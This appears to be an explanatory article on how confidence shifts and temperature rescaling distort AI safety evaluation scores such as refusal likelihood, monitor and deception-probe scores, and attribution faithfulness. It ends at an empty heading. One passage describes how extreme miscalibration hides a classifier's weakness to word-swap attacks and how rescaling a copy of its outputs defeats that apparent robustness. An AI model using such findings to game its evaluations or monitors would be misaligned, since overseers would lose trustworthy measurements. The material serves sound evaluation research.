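# How shifts in model confidence and calibration distort AI safety evaluation scores

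## Confidence, calibration and the scores built on them

AI safety evaluation measures whether an AI system behaves acceptably, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests, holds up under manipulated inputs, or writes reasoning that matches what it does. Evaluators compute many of these scores from probabilities. Some use the probabilities the model under test assigns to its own outputs, and others use a separate detector's score for suspected harm. These scores can change for reasons that have little to do with safety. For example, fine-tuning a model on harmless translation data can raise the probabilities it assigns to good and bad outputs alike. Any score computed from those probabilities then changes too, and a reader who sees only the score may mistake this for a change in safety.

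### From logits to confidence

A classifier ends its computation with a raw number called a logit for each class, and a language model ends with one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the results.

A classifier that sorts requests into harmless, unclear and harmful might give one request the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Confidence is the highest of these probabilities, here 0.665.

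Temperature is a positive number T that divides the logits before softmax does its work:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_k is the logit of option k. A low temperature concentrates the probabilities and a high one flattens them:

| Temperature | Harmless | Unclear | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

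The favoured class is the same in every row. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) point out in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-Based Explanations* that this holds for any positive T, because dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in order. Accuracy therefore stays the same while confidence ranges from 0.506 to 0.867. A confidence shift is a change of this kind in how concentrated the probabilities are.

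With only two options, the difference between their logits equals the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). Log-odds are useful because probabilities crowd together near 1. Raising the logit difference from 4 to 8 moves the probability only from 0.982 to 0.9997.

A whole answer has many tokens, and researchers combine their probabilities in different ways. Some multiply them, while others take the geometric mean or its logarithm, the average log-probability. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35 when multiplied and 0.9 as a geometric mean, so confidence figures from two papers are often not comparable. Style also affects the average. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a fine-tuned version of the open model Mistral-7B that seemed to make almost no confident mistakes. The model answered in full sentences, and because the filler could be worded in many ways, its tokens had lower probabilities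 and pulled the average down. With a lower cut-off for confidence, the fine-tuned model made more confident mistakes than the original.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often its predictions turn out right. Decker and colleagues write the condition as

P(Y = k | f(X)_k = p) = p, for every class k and every p from 0 to 1

where X is the input, Y the true class, and f(X)_k the probability that the model gives to class k. Collect all the inputs on which the model gives a class 0.8, and about 80% of them should belong to it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a paper on automated judges of model answers, asks the same of a judge's score, and notes that language models used as judges are badly overconfident when one reads the score from their next-token probabilities. Calibration belongs to a collection of predictions. Nobody can check it on a single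 one.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, and N is the total number of predictions. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at confidence 0.95, of which 40 are right, and 50 at 0.65, of which 30 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.10.

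The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. For right-or-wrong answers, it is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better.

A model's accuracy does not determine its calibration. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.60 is accurate but badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.18. If it gave the same answers with a confidence of 0.90, its ECE would drop to zero and its Brier score would halve to 0.09. A model that says yes to every question in an evenly balanced yes/no set, with a confidence of 0.50 each time, also has an ECE of zero, even though its answers are useless. Its Brier score is 0.25, which does reflect the problem.

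### Thresholds and rankings

Neither model's confidence helps anyone find its wrong answers, because it is the same for every answer. A detector needs scores that differ between cases and a threshold above which a score counts as a detection. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases it catches, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. If a detector flags 70 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 1,000 harmless ones, its TPR is 70% and its FPR is 1%.

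Unlike these two rates, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the scores are no better than guessing.

Suppose an update to the detector adds 1 to the log-odds of every score. A harmless request that scored 0.65 now scores 0.835 and crosses a threshold of 0.8. More harmful requests cross it too, so TPR and FPR both rise. The AUROC doesn't change, because the cases are still ranked in the same order. Anyone who reports only the higher TPR is reporting a spurious gain, meaning that the score has improved but what it is meant to measure has not.

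The share of answers that fall below a fixed confidence threshold does not measure how many answers are right. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) describes a question-answering system that looks up documents whenever the model's confidence in its first answer is below a threshold. With the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B and a threshold of 0.1, the system looked up documents for 25.0% of questions. After fine-tuning, it did so for only 1.6%, although the model's accuracy without documents had fallen slightly, from 54.2% to 52.5%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased the original model's lookup rate only to 30.6%, because its confidence was mostly near 0 or 1, but increased the fine-tuned model's rate to 83.5%. Fine-tuning did more than shift confidence, since the AUROC also improved, from 0.829 to 0.908.

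### The safety scores and their inputs

Six families of safety scores depend on numbers like these. Two of them concern faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output.

| Score | How an evaluator obtains it | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of input attributions | Remove the words or pixels that an explanation marks as important and see how far the probability of the prediction falls | Change in probability |
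| Faithfulness of a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) | Cut or alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes | Change in the answer or its probability |
| Refusal likelihood | Read off the probability of words that open a refusal | Token probabilities |
| Adversarial robustness | Search for small input changes that flip the prediction, often guided by how the probabilities respond | Changes in probability |
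| Monitor score | Let a second model or classifier rate inputs, reasoning or actions for signs of harm, and flag what exceeds a threshold | Detector's score |
| Probe accuracy | Train a small classifier on the model's internal activations to detect a property such as deception, and count its correct calls | Detector's score |

### Why confidence changes

One source of change is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used to set a score or threshold and the inputs it is later applied to. Decker and colleagues blanked out increasing shares of the pixels in photographs and measured the calibration error of three image classifiers on 5,000 images. The error tended to grow with the share of missing pixels. This matters for attribution scores because they depend on feeding a model inputs with pieces missing.

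Developers may also change the model itself by fine-tuning it on new data, pruning it (deleting some of its weights) or quantising it (storing the weights at lower numerical precision). Each of these can alter the logits, and with them the model's confidence, even on inputs where its answer stays the same.

Finally, the evaluator may change the procedure while keeping the model and questions fixed. For example, the evaluator may change the decoding temperature, the T used when a model samples its text, or the wording of a question. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that paraphrases of one question can produce very different distributions of answers. The evaluator may also change who appears to have given an answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that models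 are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the same answer comes from the user. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes from this that the chat format is partly responsible for miscalibration.

A model's confidence can be misleading or useful depending on when it is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) compared several versions of one 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. For the version trained by reinforcement learning, confidence measured before the first word of reasoning was worse than chance at distinguishing solved problems from unsolved ones, with an average AUROC of 0.320, compared with 0.594 for the original model. Confidence measured over the finished reasoning was useful, as a vote among the most confident tenth of the attempts reached 62.8% accuracy,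 compared with 57.4% for a vote among all of them.

### What supervised fine-tuning does

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (April 2026) examined how this affects confidence in six models, from the small BART Base to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, on three tasks: English-to-Afrikaans translation, reading comprehension (the SQuAD dataset) and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). The team computed twelve confidence metrics for each of the 18 combinations of model and task. They also tracked average log-probability and answer quality for every test item over ten epochs, or passes through the training data.

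From one epoch to the next, average log-probability rose on 51 to 68% of the test items, depending on model and task, but the answers often didn't improve. With Llama 3.1-8B on reading comprehension, confidence rose without a rise in quality in 44.9% of all changes, and both rose in only 8.3%. For BART on mathematics, the figures were 61.4% and 1.6%. All six models showed the same imbalance on both tasks.

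The translation results look better, since for five of the six models, when confidence rose, quality rose too more often than not. Part of the contrast probably comes from how quality is measured. The study grades mathematics by exact match, so a wrong answer that stays wrong counts as "no improvement", whereas the translation metric picks up small gains. The figures show that log-probability rises whether or not quality does, but not that answers usually got worse. For Llama on reading comprehension, however, quality fell while confidence rose on 51% of items between the first epoch and the end of training.

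The paper suggests that fine-tuning concentrates probability around the style of the training examples, so confidence partly measures resemblance to the training data. It found only a small correlation between confidence and resemblance on reading comprehension and mathematics.

The study reports that calibration worsened in 112 of 216 configurations and improved in 104, but this headline count deserves less weight. "Calibration" here means the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how well confidence ranks outputs by quality (1 is perfect, 0 is random) and does not measure whether the probabilities match any frequency. The count also appears to use the raw sign of each change, although for several of the twelve metrics, such as entropy, a high value means low confidence, so a falling ratio is an improvement. Changes in metrics with opposite directions would then cancel, leaving the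 total near even whatever happened. For average log-probability, the ranking improved in 13 of the 18 combinations. Four of the five declines were on mathematics, and they were large, between 0.26 and 0.47.

### Reinforcement learning and preference training

Most chat models go through further training on rewards or human preferences. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a question, checks them, and raises the probability of those that beat the group's average. Mean confidence climbed from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Over five benchmarks the results were as follows:

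| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Overconfidence | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |

Calibration improved as measured by ECE alone. But higher accuracy can by itself narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy, so Ma and colleagues also report overconfidence, the calibration error over the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. (Their overconfidence values are higher than the ECE, which is impossible under the printed formula, so they presumably averaged over those bins alone.) Overconfidence got worse, and confidence became less reliable for separating right answers from wrong ones. The training objective helps explain this because it counts only the probability assigned to correct answers. It doesn't reward doubt, and a model can reach the maximum by putting all its probability on one correct answer.

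Xie and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, training Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data. ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.135 with GRPO and to 0.117 with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They credit both falls to higher accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning reduced ECE to 0.034 and raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. This seems to conflict with the April study, but Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on all the test tasks and also on the yes/no question "Is this answer correct?", which they used to measure confidence on open-ended tasks. Supervised fine-tuning can evidently improve calibration when the training data include the judgement being calibrated.

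Huang and colleagues asked original models and their post-trained versions factual questions, and counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The post-trained versions gave many more of them. Removing the chat formatting lowered the number, but it stayed well above that of the original models. The increase therefore comes partly from the test procedure and partly from the new weights. The exact counts differ between the paper's tables, so only the direction of the effect is reliable.

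## When a change in confidence is a confound and when it is a real change

Post-training can change a model's confidence, its answers, or both. When a safety score rises afterwards, an evaluator has to work out which of these raised it.

The general problem is one of construct validity, which is how well a score represents what it is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts and found weaknesses in how the benchmarks define what they measure, choose tasks and compute scores. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five harm benchmarks on 13 open models, varying the prompts and the scoring method separately. The models at the top and bottom of the safety ranking mostly kept their places, but the fine-tuned models' ranks changed considerably. That is a reason to distrust small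 gains after fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that confidence caused the changes in rank.

### Confounds, mediators and noise

In epidemiology, a confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of age, which affects both a person's risk of Alzheimer's disease and their risk of dying. A study that doesn't adjust for age will therefore give a wrong estimate of how deadly the disease is.

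A confidence shift caused by fine-tuning doesn't fit this definition, because it comes after the fine-tuning. It fits a pattern that Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, classes as measurement error, in which the treatment affects the record of the outcome but not the outcome itself. Bulbulia imagines ancient societies in which belief in powerful gods led record keepers to exaggerate how complex their society was. A historian who trusted the records would conclude that such beliefs make societies more complex, even if they don't. Similarly, in a measurement confound, the intervention changes something that affects the score without changing the property the score is meant to measure.

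Random noise also pulls a score away from the property being measured, but in no consistent direction. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models the same harmful requests five times, with settings that should produce the same answer every time. Depending on the model, the verdict still varied on 5 to 12% of the requests, probably because of small differences in hardware arithmetic and inconsistent judging by the model that graded the answers. Averaging over more runs reduces this noise but doesn't remove a confound, which would still produce the same false gain, only with a narrower error bar.

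A mediator lies on the causal path from the intervention to the outcome. In Schuler and colleagues' example, a person's income and education affect their diet, and diet affects their heart. Confidence can likewise mediate the effect of training on safety. Suppose a chatbot samples its replies, and training puts more probability on refusing dangerous requests. Users then get fewer dangerous answers because confidence rose.

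| Case | What happens | Effect of correcting the score for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confound | The intervention moves confidence, which moves the score but not the property | Removes a false gain |
| Mediator | The intervention moves confidence, which moves the property and so the score | Removes a real gain |
| Direct change | The intervention moves the property without going through confidence | Leaves the gain in place |
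| Noise | The score varies at random | Leaves the noise in place |

The first two rows can look identical in the data, since confidence and the score rise together in both. Schuler and colleagues stress that statistical analysis generally cannot show what role a third variable plays. Researchers have to decide that from what they know about the system, and the same variable may play different roles in different settings.

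### Four premises

The claim that a gain is spurious because of confidence rests on four premises:

1. The score depends on confidence.
2. The intervention moved confidence.
3. The property does not depend on confidence.
4. The movement in confidence is large enough to explain the gain.

**The score depends on confidence.** An evaluator can test this on a single model by saving its logits, dividing them by several temperatures and recomputing the score at each one. The model's top answers stay the same, so any change in the score comes from confidence. Scores that use only the top answer, such as plain accuracy, don't depend on confidence. The test should cover a wide range of temperatures, because some scores barely change under one rescaling and drop by half under another.

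To tell whether an intervention moved confidence, the evaluator needs to measure confidence on the same inputs and in the same way before and after it. Keeping the method the same is easy to get wrong, because measured confidence depends on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) therefore measures the probability of the same answer with no lead-in, after "Answer:" and after "Guess:". If the prompt template changed between two evaluations, measured confidence may have moved without any change in the model. The measurements should also come from the tokens that the safety score uses, not from filler like the Mistral model's full sentences. If the score involves deleting or altering part of the input, the evaluator should also measure confidence on the altered inputs, since it may have shifted only there.

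**The property does not depend on confidence.** Whether this premise holds depends on what the property is and how people use the system, so data alone can't settle it. The premise holds for the faithfulness of an explanation, because rescaling takes place after the model has computed its logits, and the words that produced those logits are the same at every temperature. It fails for the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot refuses when it samples its replies, because that share depends directly on the probability of refusing. It also fails when calibration is itself the property of interest, as it would be for a medical model whose probabilities doctors use to decide on further tests.

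Fine-tuning is harder to judge than rescaling because it changes the model's weights, so it may change both confidence and the property being evaluated. The evaluator then needs a second measure of the property that doesn't use probabilities, such as a count of the harmful answers users receive.

A shift in confidence can fully explain a change in score only if the shift is large enough. Suppose fine-tuning raises a score from 0.12 to 0.25. To test whether the shift explains the gain, the evaluator rescales the original model's logits until its average confidence matches the fine-tuned model's, then recomputes the score. If the original model now scores 0.25, the confidence shift is enough to explain the gain. If it scores 0.16, the shift explains 0.04 of the 0.13 gain, and something else must explain the rest.

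This test is limited because a single temperature cannot reproduce a shift that affects some inputs more than others. Even a perfect match shows only that a change in confidence could have produced the whole gain, because the property might also have improved while another change lowered the score. Still, a critic who has established only the first two premises has given a reason to suspect the gain but has not shown that it is spurious.

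### Dividing the logits by a temperature

The rescaling test works because its effects follow from the softmax formula. For any two options a and b, the denominators cancel, which leaves

log(p_a / p_b) = (z_a − z_b) / T

The right-hand side has the same sign at every temperature, so the top answer never changes. With two classes, the left-hand side is the log-odds, so the log-odds scale by exactly 1/T.

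With three or more classes, this holds for each pair of classes but not for one class against all the others combined. The earlier request with logits 2, 1 and 0 has log-odds for "harmless" of 0.69 at T = 1 and 0.03 at T = 2, rather than half of 0.69.

Probabilities behave less simply than log-odds. With two classes and a logit margin m between them, the favoured class has the probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m / T))

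Suppose a classifier labels a message "harmful" with a margin of 4 over "harmless". An evaluator deletes the words that an explanation marks as important, and the margin falls to 1. Some faithfulness measures use the resulting drop in probability as their score.

| Temperature | Probability before | Probability after | Drop in probability | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 12 |
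| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.731 | 0.251 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.622 | 0.258 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.731 | 0.562 | 0.169 | 0.75 |

In every row, the same words are deleted and the classifier answers "harmful" both before and after the deletion, but the drop in probability ranges from about 0.02 to 0.26. The drop is small at very low temperatures, where both probabilities are close to 1, and at very high temperatures, where both are close to 0.5. It is largest near T = 1.4, at about 0.27.

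Knowing that a model became less confident is therefore not enough to predict the direction of the error. Raising T from 0.5 to 1 doubles the score. Raising it from 1 to 2 leaves the score almost unchanged, although confidence in the original message falls from 0.98 to 0.88. Raising it from 2 to 4 cuts the score by a third.

Rescaling can also change which of two inputs shows the larger drop in probability. Suppose a second message's margin falls from 1 to 0.2 when the evaluator deletes the marked words. At T = 1 its probability drops by 0.18, less than the first message's 0.25. At T = 0.5 it drops by 0.28, more than the first message's 0.12. Measuring the drop in log-odds avoids this reversal, because a temperature divides both drops by the same number. But two models with different logit scales would still get different scores.

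Psychologists know this problem from memory research. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people learn a list of words well or poorly and try to recall it after a short or a long delay. In the paper's illustration, the longer delay weakens memory by the same amount in both groups, but the recall rate falls by 0.16 in the group that learned the list well and by 0.30 in the group that learned it poorly, because the curve that links memory strength to recall is not a straight line. A researcher could correctly report that recall fell faster in the group that learned the list poorly, but would be wrong to infer that memory faded faster in that group.

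### When rescaling changes a ranking

With two classes, a larger margin means a higher probability at any temperature, so rescaling keeps the cases in the same order and leaves the AUROC unchanged.

With more classes, the ranking of items by top probability can change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with three classes:

| Item | Logits | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 3 |
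|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Second | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The first item's top class has two rivals, each with a logit 1 below its own. The second item's top class has one rival only 0.1 below and another 3 below. At T = 1, the close rival takes nearly half of the second item's probability, so the second item's top class has a lower probability than the first's. Raising the temperature increases the probability of distant rivals more than that of close ones. The first item's top class loses more probability because both of its rivals gain.

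Such swaps seem to matter for more inputs than the paper argues. It limits the problem to a "vanishingly small subset" of inputs, those whose top probabilities are equal at the chosen temperature. But two inputs have equal top probabilities only at the point where they swap places. Few pairs will be at that exact point at any given temperature, but many may have already passed it. In a four-class example in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), the order of three images is different at each of three temperatures (0.3, 1 and 3).

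Neither example shows how often this happens in practice, but *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a possible case. It compares softmax confidence with another way of telling a network's right answers from its wrong ones. Networks trained with the usual cross-entropy loss had larger logits and a slightly higher AUROC for softmax confidence, about 0.84 compared with 0.82 to 0.83 for the others. The paper suggests that the larger logits may have given softmax an advantage. However, the gap is small and the networks differed in training as well as logit size, so the result doesn't demonstrate a confound.

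### Adding a constant

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, adding a constant to just one class's logit shifts every case's log-odds by that constant.

When the earlier detector's log-odds all rose by 1, its AUROC stayed the same but it flagged more requests at a fixed threshold. Rescaling also preserves the AUROC, but it stretches or squeezes the log-odds around zero, so a threshold of 0.5, where the log-odds are zero, flags the same requests as before. A threshold of 0.8 flags different requests, because at T = 2 a request needs an original score of 0.94 to reach it. Adding 1 to the log-odds changes the results at both thresholds, since a request then needs an original score of only 0.60 to reach 0.8 and 0.27 to reach 0.5.

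Adding the same constant to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a shift that varies between cases can change it. If the scores of harmless requests rise and those of harmful ones don't, the two groups overlap more and the AUROC falls.

| Quantity | All logits divided by T | Same constant added to one class's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer | Unchanged | Can change |
| Mix of sampled answers | Changes | Changes |
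| Share of cases above a fixed threshold, two classes | Changes, unless the threshold is 0.5 | Changes |
| Drop in probability after a deletion | Changes, in either direction | Changes, in either direction |
| Drop in log-odds after a deletion, two classes | Divided by T | Unchanged |
| ECE and Brier score | Usually change | Usually change |
| AUROC of a two-class detector's score | Unchanged | Unchanged |
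| AUROC of the top probability, three or more classes | Can change | Can change |

Pedersen and colleagues describe how a mistake about measures of this sort influenced American policing. Studies of eyewitness line-ups used a measure called probative value and concluded that showing suspects one at a time worked better than showing them side by side. By 2013, a third of US police precincts had adopted the sequential method. Later researchers used signal detection theory, which measures separately how well witnesses can tell a guilty suspect from an innocent one and how willing they are to pick anyone at all. With those measures, the claimed advantage disappeared.

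### A test with saved logits

Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, ran the rescaling test on language models. They asked models whether one variable directly causes another, using six published causal graphs on subjects such as liver disease and river ecology. One of their measures of confidence came from the logits of "Yes" and "No". For Gemma-4-31B and Qwen2.5-72B, they divided the saved logits by a range of temperatures and recomputed everything.

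Raising the temperature changed none of the answers. It improved Gemma's calibration error and Brier score, which suggests that Gemma's original logits were too far apart. Qwen's scores changed less. For both models, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones stayed nearly the same. In exact arithmetic it would not change. The small changes probably come from rounding, since many of the confidences were so close to 1 that a computer may store them as equal.

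Gemma's lower calibration error reflects a real gain in how closely its probabilities match its accuracy, but it would be spurious to count it as a gain in Gemma's ability to judge causes. For that second claim, all four premises of a confound hold by construction: the score depends on confidence, the rescaling changed confidence, the judgements stayed fixed, and nothing else changed that could explain the improvement.

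The study's largest graph is an extreme case, since only one in 126 ordered pairs of variables is a real causal link. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, Gemma's logits gave an ECE of 0.984, a Brier score of 0.992 and an AUROC of 0.500. A model that answers yes to every pair with complete confidence would get exactly these figures. (Kumar and colleagues square the gap in each bin, so their ECE is not comparable with the values in other papers.) A very high temperature would lower the confidence to about 0.5 and the ECE to about 0.24, but the model would still be wrong on 125 of every 126 pairs.

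### Is a model at another temperature a different system?

One might object that a model running at T = 2 is a different system from one running at T = 0.5, so a difference in their safety scores may reflect a real difference in safety.

For a model that samples its answers, the objection is right, because a change in confidence changes how often the model complies. Suppose refusing a dangerous request has a logit margin of 4 over complying. Out of 10,000 such requests, the model would comply with about 3 at temperature T = 0.5, 180 at T = 1 and 1,190 at T = 2. Temperature also changed behavior in Larsen's tests, where the share of harmful requests on which Llama 3.1 8B gave inconsistent responses across five runs rose from 5.1% at T = 0 to 23.6% at T = 1.

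*ECUAS$_n$* (2026) studies how to score systems that give a confidence with each answer. In one experiment, it drew answers from probabilities rescaled by different temperatures, but took the confidence in each answer from the original, calibrated probabilities. Results got steadily worse on every classification task as the temperature rose. The quality of the confidence estimates had not changed, so the decline came from worse answers.

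The objection also applies to systems that act on confidence directly. The question-answering system that looked up documents when its confidence was low would have behaved differently at another temperature, even if its first answers had been the same.

A change in confidence is a confound when the system uses only the model's top answer. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) studied a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The classifier was tested against an attack that swaps words in a review until the label flips, using the classifier's probabilities to guide the search. It labeled 20% of the attacked reviews correctly. Dividing its logits by a very small temperature raised this to 59%, although the division doesn't change the label it gives any review.

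They then ran the attack on a recalibrated copy and tried the altered reviews on the overconfident classifier. Its accuracy fell back to 20%. The extreme probabilities had only made it harder to find reviews that could fool the classifier. A developer could still claim that the classifier resists attackers who don't recalibrate, but that is a much weaker claim than robustness, and an attacker can get around the defence by rescaling a copy of the outputs.

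Temperature can also produce a real improvement if developers use it during training, because it then affects the weights. Raina and colleagues trained classifiers at T = 200 and recalibrated them before the attack so that extreme confidence could not protect them. These classifiers were 31% accurate under attack, compared with 21% for classifiers trained at T = 1 and given the same attack. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88.6% to 87.6%.

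## Faithfulness of input attributions measured by drops in probability

An input attribution scores each part of an input, such as a word or a patch of pixels, by how much it contributed to a model's answer. A developer might use one to check whether a model flagged a message because of a threat in it or the sender's dialect. The check is useful only if the attribution describes the model accurately. Researchers have no list of the words that produced an answer, so they usually test an attribution by deleting the words it ranks highest and measuring how far the answer's probability falls.

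### How the scores work

DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two standard scores in 2020. Let p(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its predicted class on the full input x, and let R be the words that the attribution ranks highest. After words are removed, p still refers to that original class, even if the model now assigns a higher probability to another.

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

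sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model's prediction depended on the words the attribution selected, while a low sufficiency score is good because it means those words were enough by themselves to support the prediction.

Both scores depend on how many words R contains, so evaluators average over several sizes. With K sizes, and R_k as the set of words deleted at step k, the average for comprehensiveness is

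AOPC = (1/K) · Σ_k [p(x) − p(x without R_k)]

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is based on a plot of the model's probability against the amount of text deleted. If a model is 0.95 confident and its probability falls to 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 as words are deleted, the drops are 0.15, 0.35 and 0.45, and the AOPC is their average, 0.32.

Confidence affects the score through p(x), the probability on the intact input, which appears in every term. If removing the evidence returns a two-class model to 0.5, a perfect attribution scores 0.45 when the model started at 0.95 but only 0.10 when it started at 0.60. The probability subtracted from p(x) also depends on confidence, which can shift separately on damaged and intact inputs. Even using the same temperature for both kinds of input can change the drop from 0.02 to 0.26, as the earlier margin example showed.

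Temperature can also change which of two explanations of the same answer looks more faithful. With two classes and a single deletion, the ranking stays the same because a lower margin means a lower probability at every temperature. The ranking can change when the score averages over several deletions. Suppose a model's margin on a message is 4, and the evaluator deletes one word and then a second. Under explanation A, the margin falls to 1 after the first deletion and stays there after the second. Under explanation B, it stays at 4 after the first deletion and falls to −1 after the second.

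| Average drop | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, T = 1 | 0.251 | 0.357 |
| Probability, T = 4 | 0.169 | 0.147 |
| Log-odds, T = 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Explanation B ranks as more faithful at T = 1 and explanation A at T = 4, although the model and both explanations are the same. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, reconstruct eight faithfulness criteria in a common form that allows the underlying score to be either a probability or a logit. They accept a reconstruction if it matches the original up to a positive multiplier and an added constant, since neither can change a ranking. Softmax is nonlinear, so the choice between probabilities and log-odds can change which explanation counts as more faithful.

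### Pruned language models

Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, measured how shrinking a model changes these scores. They took five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and removed up to 16 of each model's 32 or 36 attention layers, which combine information from different words. They removed the layers one at a time, starting with those that changed their input least. They tracked accuracy, calibration error, and the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of two attribution methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, on eight datasets. Both methods blank out random parts of the input and fit a simple additive model to the resulting probabilities.

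Removing up to eight layers usually cost less than 0.06 in accuracy. The faithfulness scores were much less steady, as some of the LIME results show:

| Model and dataset | Layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| | 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| | 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| | 16 | 0.807 | 0.373 | 0.110 |
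| Llama-2 7B, film reviews (SST-2) | 0 | 0.494 | 0.108 | 0.052 |
| | 4 | 0.491 | 0.233 | 0.074 |
| | 12 | 0.491 | −0.012 | −0.110 |
| | 16 | 0.491 | 0.246 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3 8B, tweets (TweetEval) | 0 | 0.520 | 0.016 | 0.166 |
| | 16 | 0.350 | 0.272 | 0.223 |

On film reviews, Llama-2's probabilities seem to have changed while its answers stayed nearly fixed. Its accuracy was near chance and identical at every pruning depth in the table, which suggests that the pruned versions gave practically every review the same label. Comprehensiveness still ranged from about zero to 0.25. On tweets, pruning lowered Llama-3's accuracy to nearly the one-in-three rate of guessing, while its comprehensiveness rose seventeenfold, which probably doesn't mean that the model had become easier to explain.

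Tropeano and colleagues judged that pruning made explanations less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method. Calibration got worse in 31 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The decline was fairly steady on multiple-choice questions. Most of the erratic movement came from the sentiment tasks, whose labels are only one or two tokens long. The team suspects that noise in single tokens averages out over longer labels.

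Tropeano and colleagues suggest that lower average confidence partly explains the lower faithfulness scores, since confidence enters both formulas, but they did not isolate this effect. Their other explanation is that the deleted layers made small changes that still mattered to how the model used particular words. The words that LIME picked out matched human annotators' choices almost as well after pruning as before. The team infers that the pruned model relied less on those words, but a model that relied on them just as much and had flatter probabilities could produce the same pattern.

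The rescaling test described earlier would help to separate these possibilities. The evaluator would delete the same words for both models, rescale the original model's probabilities so that its average confidence on full texts matches the pruned model's, and recompute both scores. The evaluator should then repeat the test with a separate temperature for the shortened texts. In a further run, the evaluator should rerun LIME and Kernel SHAP on the rescaled probabilities, because a temperature changes the numbers they are fitted to and may change which words they select.

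Confidence probably wouldn't explain all the results. Removing one layer from Llama-3 moved comprehensiveness on the yes/no questions from well above sufficiency to well below it. With two classes, a shared temperature can't reverse that order for any single text and deletion size, and it is unlikely to reverse the averages by so much. The version with four layers missing also lacks that layer, yet it scores almost normally. Scores dipped and recovered in the same way on four other datasets. This could be a real interaction between layers or a fault in one run, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on the result.

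### Comparing one model with another

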